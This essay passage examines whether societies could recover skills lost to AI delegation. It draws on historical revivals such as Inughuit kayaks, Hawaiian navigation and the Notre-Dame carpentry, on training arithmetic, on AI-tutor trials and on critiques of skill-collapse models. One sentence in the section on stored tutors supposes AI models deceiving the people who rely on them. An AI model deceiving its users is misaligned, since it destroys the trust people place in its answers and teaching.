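After the difficulties of 2020, the NHS tried to recruit emergency staff in advance. It tested a Health and Care Reserve at ten sites from March 2021 and established it that September. NHS England told the inquiry that the scheme had recruited 4,000 reservists to help with winter pressures and vaccination. Members complete their checks beforehand and commit to 20 to 32 days a year to keep their skills up to date, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*. That yearly commitment is about what the HCPC asks of someone returning after two to five years away, so a reserve spreads the relearning over the years between emergencies. NHS England's figures show that people will join, but not how many would turn up in another pandemic.

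The emergency registers have closed. The GMC removed the last doctors from its list on 13 March 2024 (*Closing temporary emergency registration*). Two years later, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that hospitals be able to expand their capacity at short notice (*Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*).

Other recent schemes try to avoid a recall. In May 2025 the US Department of Transportation offered air traffic controllers who were eligible to retire, but under the compulsory retirement age of 56, an annual bonus of 20% of basic pay to stay. In August 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, agreed to run the EU Cybersecurity Reserve with €36 million of EU funding over three years. The reserve consists of companies that commit in advance to help after a major attack. If no attack comes, governments can use the time they have booked for preparation. The companies practise every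 day because incident response is their ordinary business.

A similar reserve for work now delegated to AI would need people who keep practising the work without AI. Lists of recent leavers worked reasonably well for the regulators in 2020, but they would become less useful each year as more of the people on them had spent their last working years relying on AI.

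## What is lost when the last practitioners retire or die?

A list of former staff is useful only while the people on it are alive and remember the work. Written knowledge lasts longer, since people can still learn from a 1950 manual whatever its author managed to put into words. But tacit knowledge is lost unless someone learns it while its last holder can still teach. Anyone who comes later has to rediscover what the expert knew, which may take far longer and may not succeed.

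### Kayaks in northwest Greenland

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland lost the ability to make several tools after an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. They could not hunt caribou, hunted seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered kayaks but could not build one, and they had no old ones to copy because custom required them to bury the dead with their possessions.

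The date and cause of the loss are both in doubt. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that the tools were already missing when British explorers first met the Inughuit in the 1810s, and LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, also place the loss before that meeting. If so, an epidemic in the 1820s would have come too late to explain it. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes a slower decline, in which an isolated and shrinking population stopped building things that needed wood. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2017), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated the remains of a kayak from the region and concluded that people had used kayaks there until shortly before the colonial period. If a shortage of wood came first, the Inughuit may have lost the skill because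 they stopped using it, as people do when they delegate a task.

The recovery is better documented. In the early 1860s about 16 Inuit from Baffin Island in Canada reached the Inughuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after his second killing, so the Inughuit gained their teachers by chance. In 1903 one of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. He also said the migrants had adopted the Inughuit's sledges, which were better than their own. *Living in an oasis* reports that Qillarsuaq decided to leave about six years after he came, so much of the teaching probably happened in those years.

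Boyd and colleagues say that the Inughuit took up the tools immediately and that their population, which had fallen to about a hundred, then grew. Their first new kayaks were wide, like those of Baffin Island, and the design took another half century to return to the slimmer shape used elsewhere in West Greenland.

### Navigators in Hawaii

Voyages between Hawaii and Tahiti ended around the 14th century. By the early 1970s, nobody in Hawaii could navigate across an ocean by the stars and swells. The Polynesian Voyaging Society wanted to make the trip without instruments and knew of only one Polynesian who could navigate this way, Tevake. Nainoa Thompson recalls in *Finding a Way* that Tevake had not yet agreed to help when he said goodbye to his family, put to sea in an old canoe and never came back.

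The society then found Mau Piailug on Satawal, a Micronesian island of about 600 people. Satawal cannot grow enough food, so its navigators still went to sea to fish. In 1976 Mau guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* about 2,500 miles to Tahiti.

Thompson, who was in his early twenties, first tried to teach himself. He read books, took university courses and spent hundreds of hours in a planetarium with the astronomer Will Kyselka. In March 1978 he set out for Tahiti as navigator, but the heavily loaded canoe capsized in a gale within hours, and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, disappeared after going for help on a surfboard. The accident convinced Thompson that the group needed a teacher, although bad navigation had not caused it. Mau agreed to train him in 1979. This depended on Mau's willingness as well as his survival, because teaching an outsider broke with custom, as the National Library of Medicine's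 *The Legacy Continues* notes.

Thompson spent two winters with Mau, often on a fishing boat. He found the swells hardest to learn. Mau steered different courses into the waves so that Thompson could feel how the boat's movement changed, which he could not have learned from a book or planetarium. In spring 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back. The Polynesian Voyaging Society puts his training with Kyselka and Mau at three years. Mau had started as an infant, when his grandfather sat him in tide pools to sense the water.

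Thompson also had to invent part of the method. Mau judged latitude by the height of the North Star, which is 7 degrees above the horizon at Satawal but 22 degrees in Hawaii, too high to estimate by eye. Thompson realised that at Hawaii's latitude the gap between the top and bottom stars of the Southern Cross equals the gap between the bottom star and the horizon, about 6 degrees. Hawaiians had regained the ability to make the voyage, but with a mixture of Micronesian practice and modern astronomy that their ancestors might not have recognised.

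### Carpenters at Notre-Dame

When fire destroyed most of the roof of Notre-Dame de Paris in 2019, many people doubted that anyone still had the skills to rebuild its 13th-century timber frame, according to the magazine Geographical. Medieval carpenters had hewn each beam from a freshly felled oak. A hewer marks a line along the log, chops notches down to the line, splits off the wood between the notches and smooths the surface with a broad axe. Sawmills had made hewing by hand almost obsolete in France.

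A few people had kept squaring logs by axe. In 1981 the ethnologist François Calame met one of them, a Croatian-born woodcutter, and in 1992 he founded Charpentiers sans Frontières (Carpenters Without Borders), whose workshops spread the technique. Builders at Guédelon in Burgundy have been putting up a castle by 13th-century methods since the late 1990s. *‘They Said It Was Impossible’* (Willsher, 2022) describes how they relearned forgotten crafts, and *La mise en œuvre d’une charpente à chevrons-formant-fermes* (Épaud, 2020) studies a medieval type of roof frame that they had built.

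Even so, France had too few axe-hewers for the job. In *Former les charpentiers et les charpentières de bois vert*, Brihiez, Lefevre and Rambaud (2024) describe a course they ran for staff of Ateliers Perrault, one of the two firms that shared the contract. A Perrault carpenter said in Paris.fr's *Brieuc de Keranflec'h, carpenter* (2024) that the firm had never hewn beams by axe before. Perrault began work in December 2022 and finished the choir frame in January 2024. According to The Art Newspaper (2024), the whole project took more than 60 carpenters and 1,300 oaks and was complete by March 2024, about two years after the contract was awarded.

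Those two years followed three decades of revival, and the trainees were professional carpenters who needed to learn one new technique. They also had modern help. Two architecture students had measured the old frame in 2014, and engineers modelled the new one on computers. According to a carpenter's account, *Photos of Reconstruction of Notre Dame Cathedral by Yogan* (Yogan, 2023), a sawmill squared two sides of each log and left the other two to be hewn with axes.

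### Why small groups lose skills

The revivals needed few teachers to start with, but a group that stays small may be unable to keep a complex skill. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich set out a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In it, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than that person, because copying is imperfect, but a few do better through luck or experiment. A larger group has more of these lucky learners, so its best member is more likely to surpass the best of the previous generation. On average, skill changes in each generation by:

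change in skill = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill declines if the number of people in the group, *N*, is below e^(α/β − 0.577), where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and *β* is how much the copies vary. This threshold is about 83 people when *α* is five times *β*, 616 when it is seven times, and 4,550 when it is nine times, so a skill that is hard to copy needs a much larger group to sustain it.

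Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, whose people had a simpler set of tools than their ancestors after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the tools may have been adequate for the environment, so their simplicity does not necessarily mean that people had failed to copy better ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that evidence from hunter-gatherers does not generally support a link between population and complexity, and that the models rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010, in a sample of only ten societies, that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones.

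The model's assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner is especially doubtful for a modern profession, where most trainees learn from whoever works near them. The model is still a useful reminder that what matters is how many people practise a skill where learners can watch them. A country of 300 million with 50 practitioners therefore counts as a small group, and delegation can reduce the number of practitioners that far without anybody dying.

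### How fast a few experts can become many

Suppose each expert trains *k* people in a period *T*, and all of them then become teachers. The pool multiplies by (1 + k) every period, so the time to grow from *n* experts to *N* is:

time = T × ln(N/n) ÷ ln(1 + k)

If each expert trains four people every two years, 100,000 experts become a million in about 2.9 years, and 10,000 do so in about 5.7 years. These figures assume continuous growth. If training happens in whole two-year courses, it takes four and six years. Losing nine-tenths of the experts adds less than three years under continuous growth, and on these assumptions even a single survivor could lead to a million experts in about 17 years. This supports the sceptics' view, because a society could let most of its experts go and still rebuild within a decade.

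The result depends on generous assumptions, however. The table changes them one at a time and then combines two of them.

| Assumption | Years to reach 1,000,000 from 100,000 | From 10,000 | Added by the tenfold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trainees per expert every two years | 2.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Experts spend three-quarters of their teaching time on urgent work | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Only three in ten trainees become experts | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
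| Training takes ten years | 14.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Training takes ten years and experts are also needed for urgent work | 33.2 | 66.4 | 33.2 |

Both kinds of shortfall have happened. After the 1981 strike, American air traffic controllers had to supervise recruits while keeping aircraft apart. About three in ten of those who started the Navy's wartime radio course became technicians.

Imperfect copying also lowers quality. If each trainee reaches only 90% of the teacher's skill, and each teacher has four trainees, the average skill of the pool falls by 8% in each round. Average skill would be about 78% of the original after the roughly three rounds needed when starting with 10,000 experts, but 47% after the nine rounds needed when starting with one. Practice could make up some of this loss, but only if the new experts can tell when they are doing the job badly.

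The formula's result is far from what happened in Hawaii. If each navigator had trained four people every two years, one navigator in 1979 would have become about six billion by 2007. That year, Mau made Thompson and four other Hawaiians master navigators, according to MDWiki's *Nainoa Thompson*. Hawaii did not need thousands of navigators, and others could navigate without holding the title, but the formula assumes a two-year course, which does not describe a master teaching a few chosen people over decades.

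When *n* is zero, the formula gives no answer, and faster courses or larger classes can't help. The Inughuit were in that position until outsiders came. Today a country could usually look abroad for a teacher, if another country had kept the skill.

### Fewer young people are entering exposed jobs

An occupation can also lose its future experts by not hiring beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is thus about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers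 show no comparable gap.

The gap has widened, though the published figures are not all directly comparable. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for conditions at each firm. By the simpler measure the researchers now prefer, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

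Whether AI caused the employment gap for young workers is unsettled. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept growing well after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. Stanford's economic policy institute SIEPR says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That is early for AI to be the cause, since ChatGPT was not available until the end of November that year.

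The cause of the fall in hiring matters for the supply of experts mainly because it affects how long the fall will last. Employers might hire more beginners when interest rates fall, but they have less reason to if AI does beginners' work more cheaply.

A 19% gap is modest in itself. If entry to a profession stayed 19% lower for forty years, the profession would end up 19% smaller, and rebuilding it would take about three months longer under the formula's optimistic assumptions. This estimate does not account for the possibility that new hires learn less because they work with AI, as in the experiments on never-skilling.

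A complete halt in hiring would be far more serious, but its effects would appear slowly. Suppose people enter a profession at 25, become experts at 35 and retire at 65, and that the same number entered each year before the halt.

| Years since entry stopped | Workforce left | Experts left | Youngest worker | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 25 | 45 |
| 10 | 75% | 100% | 35 | 50 |
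| 20 | 50% | 67% | 45 | 55 |
| 30 | 25% | 33% | 55 | 60 |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The number of experts stays the same for ten years because people who joined before the halt are still finishing their training. It then falls steadily. After thirty years a third of the experts are left, all of them at least 55. If a newcomer needs ten years of supervised work, the deadline for hiring beginners again is year 30, because the youngest experts will retire ten years later. The deadline could be later if some experts were willing to teach past 65, but it would be earlier if experts had spent their last decades leaving the work to AI.

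## Can records and AI tutors stand in for missing experts?

The Inughuit had no writing and no old kayaks to copy. Sceptics reply that a modern society forgets less because it records what it knows in writing, film and code, and that people can learn from AI when human teachers are scarce. If records or AI tutors could replace teachers, a shortage of surviving experts would delay recovery much less than the training arithmetic implies.

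### What drawings leave out

A drawing preserves the shape, size and material of a part, and a manual preserves the approved way to make or use it. Both tend to omit the small fixes workers made without telling anyone, the designs engineers tried and rejected, and the sounds an experienced operator uses to judge when to stop a machine. Film captures movements but not how hard to press, and code preserves a procedure exactly but often omits the reasons for it.

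NASA ran into these gaps when it studied the F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V Moon rocket at liftoff. Sixty-five F-1s flew between 1967 and 1973, according to Space.com's *Blast from the Past*. NASA still had all the design documents, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *How NASA Brought the F-1 Rocket Engine Back To Life*, but they were not enough to recreate the engine. The original engineers had built, tested and changed parts under severe time pressure. Workers had also built each engine by hand, so each had quirks that nobody wrote down.

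Young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama therefore studied the hardware as well as the paperwork. They took an engine apart. They also collected other parts from museums and scanned them to make computer models, as Physics Today's *NASA tests Saturn V engine parts* (2013) describes. On 10 January 2013 they fired a gas generator, the part that drives the engine's pumps, for 20 seconds. Modern instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, according to NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center*.

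People who had not built the F-1 could therefore learn a good deal about it forty years later. But they fired only one component of the engine, and NASA did not put the F-1 back into production. They also had surviving engines to examine, a working test stand, and colleagues who had spent their careers on other rockets. With the drawings alone, they would probably have had to repeat much of the original trial and error.

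### Records of work that AI does

A process run by AI can leave very full records, because software can log every request and answer, but the method is harder to recover. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, explain that an ordinary program follows instructions that someone wrote, while a machine-learning system infers what to do from examples. It can pick up tacit knowledge this way, but what it has learned is stored as billions of numbers, which nobody can read like a manual.

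A company could therefore have many good answers on file but no account of how to produce more. It could ask the AI to explain its answers, but a model's explanation does not always match the process that produced the answer. People can also learn from finished work, as apprentices do, if they can tell which examples are good. There seems to be no published test of whether staff could take over a process using only the records an AI system left. The closest example is the Finnish accounting firm, whose staff could work out only the simpler cases from their old program's output.

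The records may also get worse as people rely on AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during live chats. The best agents followed its suggestions more and more, although this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. The researchers warn that future versions of the assistant might have fewer original solutions to learn from. A person who later studied the chat logs to learn how experts handled difficult customers could have the same problem.

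Firms could avoid some of these problems by writing down procedures while the experts are still there, perhaps with AI's help, and then checking that a newcomer can follow them. This takes staff time and helps only if they lose the AI.

### Do people learn from AI tutors?

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) followed nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group practised without AI, another used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them the answer, and a third used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers. Compared with the group without AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor. All the students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without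 AI.

The guided tutor did no harm, but it did not measurably improve exam results either, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. A society short of teachers would need AI tutors that improve results.

The support agents' experience was more encouraging. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's data on 5,172 agents, those given the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, so the researchers could see how agents worked without it. Agents who lost it after about a month worked at close to their old speed, but those who lost it after three months finished chats faster than they had before using AI.

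Agents who had followed the suggestions closely improved in this way, but those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages than before. The estimates are noisy, partly because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual kinds of chat. They also cover only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI help always leaves people less capable.

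Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they saw how customers reacted to each reply, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Neither study tested this explanation, but a more recent experiment fits it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. This group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, and was 3.9 points ahead a week later.

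Students who had used AI mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage. Those who had it write for them submitted much better essays than the control group at first, but not when they wrote again a week later without help. The students who had AI write for them were only 9% of AI users, though, and students chose how to use the tool. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to slightly above it.

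The largest trial followed students for whole semesters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students and randomly assigned the classes to use AI immediately or wait a term. The instructors themselves built coaches that answered a question with another question, tutors that set practice problems, and simulated clients for students to interview. In supervised exams without AI, students in the AI classes gained between 0.26 and 0.32 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above 60–63% of the class. The true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

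This is good evidence that AI can help experts teach, but it shows little about what happens without them. Every class had an instructor who knew the subject, chose what the AI would do and often corrected it. One instructor reported rewriting a prompt several times because the AI tutor kept giving away the answers.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing the human teacher. In the study, 2,383 adults spent an hour with an expert human tutor, with one of 13 AI tutors, or watching unrelated videos. The tutors helped with questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and each AI tutor planned its own lessons and wrote its own practice problems. On a test without help, people who had used AI scored about six percentage points higher than those who had watched videos, and within about one point of those with human tutors. The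 AI matched the human tutors in mathematics, but the result for verbal questions was inconclusive.

Northcutt and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows how much they retained. The trial had no group that practised alone, and solo practice might have produced some of the same gain. Handshake AI, which runs the platform that recruited the students, paid for the study. The GRE has official practice books and a correct answer to nearly every question, which makes it much easier to teach than a trade whose last practitioners have retired.

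### Learning a job

Few trials have tested AI tutors on the skills of a profession. The best evidence comes from surgical simulators, in which software tracks how a trainee moves the instruments and gives feedback. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with 268 participants. Trainees with AI tutoring did about as well as those taught by experts. The AI-tutored trainees were rated 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this difference came mainly from one study with a high risk of bias, and Hanna and colleagues do not recommend replacing human instructors. A second review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, covers three randomised trials with 281 medical students. One found no significant difference between AI and human tutors, and another found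 that students performed better with AI.

These systems teach movements that surgeons cannot fully describe. One of them rates a trainee on a scale from novice to expert five times a second. If someone measured today's experts' technique before they stopped working, they could therefore leave behind an AI tutor as well as a textbook. However, the trainees practised on simulators, and a real operation also involves deciding what to do when something unexpected happens.

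Two legal trials tested whether using AI improves people's later work without it. In Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four professors describe an experiment with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to summarise legal sources then did better than the others on an analysis that everyone wrote without it. Both tasks concerned the same client's problem, so the AI group may have done better because they had better summaries to work from, not because their skills had improved. According to Contractor and Reyes, a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues found that senior patent lawyers improved at unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. That is a bad sign for training newcomers, though among the support agents, the least experienced gained most while their AI assistant was working.

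### If the tutor is gone too

All these trials used working AI that the organisers trusted. A society that had switched off its AI, or no longer trusted it, would lose its AI tutors just when it most needed teachers. People could still use records, as long as they could find and read them without AI.

One reply, which has some support, is that older, simpler or separately stored models could still teach. The cheapest tutor in StudentBench was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. People learned about as much from it as from the human tutors, and it cost around seven cents a session, compared with a typical $75 for an hour with a person. Even simpler programs may be enough for some subjects. Northcutt and colleagues cite reviews from 2011 and 2014, before modern chatbots, which found that some tutoring software taught about as well as people did. Programmers can inspect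 such software line by line, but someone has to build it separately for each subject.

Whether people could trust a stored model would depend on what had gone wrong with the others. If a foreign supplier had cut off access or hackers had damaged the main systems, a copy kept offline should still be trustworthy. Its owners could check that nobody had altered it by comparing it with a digital fingerprint taken when they stored it. If people had stopped using AI because models had been deceiving them, this check would not be enough, because it shows only that the file is unchanged, and an older model from the same developer might have the same fault. People would need a model from before the problem began, or from a developer whose methods did not cause it, and someone would have to be able to identify which models qualified.

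An old model also has to be accurate enough for beginners, who are least able to notice its mistakes. Students using GPT-5.4 mini in StudentBench disputed its answers to about 11% of the mathematics problems they attempted, though some of those students were probably wrong. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools, human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted. They approved 76.4% with almost no changes and revised the rest. Without such tutors, learners would have to check the AI's answers against textbooks or by trying them out. Programmers can try out an answer by running the code, but it would be unsafe for a trainee doctor to test a doubtful dose on a patient.

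The hardware needed to run small models seems manageable. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. To give a million people 100 hours of tutoring each in a year, a country would need about 27,000 machines if each ran one tutoring session at a time for ten hours a day. At 500 watts each, they would draw about 14 megawatts, a small fraction of what one large power station produces.

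However, a country would need to have the machines and spare parts before a crisis, because it might be unable to import chips during one. The machines would also need steady electricity wherever the learners were. Even a small total demand for power can be hard to meet, as Cuba's blackouts and uninstalled solar panels show. StudentBench did not test its tutors on offline machines, and compressing a model can make it less accurate.

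An older AI model might be better at teaching people to do a job by hand than a newer one trained largely on the output of other AI systems, because the older model was trained on text written when people still did the work themselves. A government could test a stored model by giving it to trainees for six months with a set of textbooks and no expert, and then assessing them on real work. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

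## Do models predict a point past which skill cannot be recovered?

In *The enrichment paradox*, Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han of Kyungpook National University in South Korea argue that a society could become more or less unable to learn. In their model, human skill collapses once AI passes a certain level of ability, and removing the AI hardly brings it back. If they are right, stored tutors and textbooks would be of little use to such a society. Most historical cases of relearning would also be a poor guide, because the people in them had lost far less.

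### The model and its claims

The model follows human skill, *H*, and the share of work that people delegate, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's ability, *K*, is on the same scale and stays fixed. Skill changes at this rate:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first part is learning, at a speed set by *a*. People learn only from the work they still do (1 − D), and they improve more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). They also learn faster if they already have some skill (H + e), on the assumption that new skills build on earlier ones, as calculus builds on algebra. The constant *e*, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin learning, though slowly. The second part is forgetting, at a rate set by *b*.

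A second equation describes delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and even more when others are delegating. Losing skill therefore leads to more delegation, which leads to further loss of skill.

Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85. By their measure, which compares AI and human scores on professional exams and similar tests, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 by April 2025. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

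The threshold depends on where people start. Everyone in the simulation began with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them. A supplementary diagram shows that a population starting with a skill of 0.95 and very little delegation keeps nearly all its skill at any *K* below 1. In the equations, which leave out the simulation's random variation, the state in which people keep their skill becomes unstable only at *K* = 1.

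The paper also says that modest practice requirements would preserve most human skill. With *K* at 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but this is still well under half the starting level and below the paper's 0.5 threshold for resilience. Only a 40% requirement passed that threshold, with a final skill of 0.528.

### How well the data support it

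The researchers estimated the rate of forgetting, *b*, from a single figure in each of four cases, including the Polish colonoscopy study and tests of airline pilots. For example, Bastani and colleagues found a 17% gap in exam scores that arose over four sessions, so *b* is −ln(1 − 0.17) ÷ 4, or 0.047 per session. As the paper acknowledges, a formula with one adjustable number will always fit one observation. The calculation also leaves out learning, so these cases provide no information about recovery.

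The larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model had three fitted parameters and accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. Two alternative models fitted slightly better but used 16 and 30 parameters. On the BIC, a standard measure that penalises complexity (lower is better), the new model scored 521 and the alternatives 547 and 541.

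That comparison probably favors the model too much. The model's three parameters are the same for every country, so it cannot place Finland above Indonesia in 2003 without each country's starting score. Counting those 15 scores as parameters would add about 69 to its BIC and rank the model below both rivals.

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence for a collapse. The average score in richer countries fell only from 0.64 to 0.60 on the model's scale, far above zero, and many things besides the internet could have lowered it. The researchers also took delegation from the adoption data, so they did not test the second equation, which produces the threshold. They concede that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

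### Recovery in the model's own equation

The equation can be solved exactly for a society that has lost its AI and does all its own work (D = 0). The time to go from skill H₀ to H₁ is:

time = ln[(H₁ + e)(1 − H₀) ÷ ((H₀ + e)(1 − H₁))] ÷ [a(1 + e)]

Reaching 0.8 takes about 1.4/a from a starting skill of 0.5, 4.1/a from 0.05 and 5.9/a from zero. A society that starts with no skill therefore needs a little over four times as long as one that has kept half its skill, but it can still recover.

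*The enrichment paradox* gives a much longer timescale of about 1/(ae), or 100/a. With *a* at 0.05, it says skill takes about 2,000 units to rise from zero to 0.5, but the exact solution gives about 92. Regaining full skill would take 2,000 units if people kept learning at their starting rate, but in the equation they learn faster as they improve. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches the exact solution when skill starts at 0.01.

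The value of *e* also affects recovery time much less than the paper's timescale, 1/(ae), suggests. Cutting *e* from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies that timescale by a hundred but raises the actual time from zero to 0.8 only from 5.9/a to 10.6/a. This is because early gains make later ones faster, as when a few experts train many others. Recovery is impossible only if *e* and *H* are both exactly zero.

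At the paper's standard rates (*a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.03), skill recovers slightly faster than it is lost. Complete delegation takes just over 90 steps to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05, and practice without AI restores it to 0.8 in about 82.

The lock-in comes mainly from delegation. As in Lambiotte's model, people who have lost skill do better by staying with the AI, so they get almost no practice. This is a serious problem for a society that wants to stop relying on AI that is still available. A forced reversion would make people practice, and recovery time would then depend mostly on *a*.

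### From model time to years

The paper uses three values of *a* and gives no calendar unit for any of them. The units below are inferred from its data.

| Value of *a* | Used for | From 0.5 to 0.8 | From 0 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Four single cases | 1.4 sessions, weeks or months | 5.9 sessions, weeks or months |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 27 steps | 119 steps |
| 0.013 | School scores | 105 years | 457 years |

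The first value is a convention, not an estimate. The last could explain the claim that recovery takes centuries, but the same fit gives a very slow forgetting rate (*b* = 0.004). At that rate, ten years of complete delegation would lower skill only from 0.80 to 0.77, and people would regain it in about 14 years. Skill would take almost 700 years to fall to 0.05. The model would predict that a society loses nearly all its skill in a decade and then needs centuries to recover only if it combined the fast forgetting rate from one part of the paper with the slow learning rate from another.

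The school data also show that 0.013 cannot be the speed at which people learn. Each group of pupils started with no mathematics and reached about 0.6 on the model's scale by age 15. If that took ten years of schooling, *a* would be about 0.5 a year. At that speed a society could go from zero to 0.8 in about 12 years, and from 0.5 to 0.8 in under three years. Pupils have teachers and textbooks, though, so this is a reasonable guess for a country with an intact school system but too optimistic for one without.

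### Other models of lost skill

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) separates the effects of delegation and forgetting. If a learner always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at a single level. If the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine which, and a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. Without AI, however, anyone with some skill left eventually returns to full skill.

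*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes that learning depends only on how far a worker is from full potential, so beginners improve fastest. A worker who leaves half the work to AI ends up with half of that potential. The loss lasts because someone keeps choosing to use the AI. Even a manager who foresees the decline may accept it because the gains come first, and a short-sighted manager may leave the worker worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI. The simulation in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* also makes unaided learning depend only on the distance from full potential.

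The table shows how long each model's equations take to reach 0.8 without AI, compared with a start at 0.5.

| Model | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.05 | Start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Huang and Vishnoi | 1 | 1.9 | never |
| *The enrichment paradox* | 1 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Skill never recovers only if it starts at exactly zero. For a starting skill of 0.01, the figure is 2.3. Nobody has fitted any of these equations to data on people recovering skills after using AI, so their shared prediction that recovery is possible comes from the researchers' assumptions about learning.

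Two further models address how much skill is worth keeping if AI sometimes fails. In the workshop paper *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) model a person who must do a task alone whenever AI is unavailable. The best policy is to use AI at every opportunity for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often the person has access to AI. A translator who loses access one day a year might sensibly accept doing worse that day, but one who loses it every week might do better to stay in practice. In this model, dependence on AI is a trade-off that people can misjudge, but there is no point past which they cannot recover the skill.

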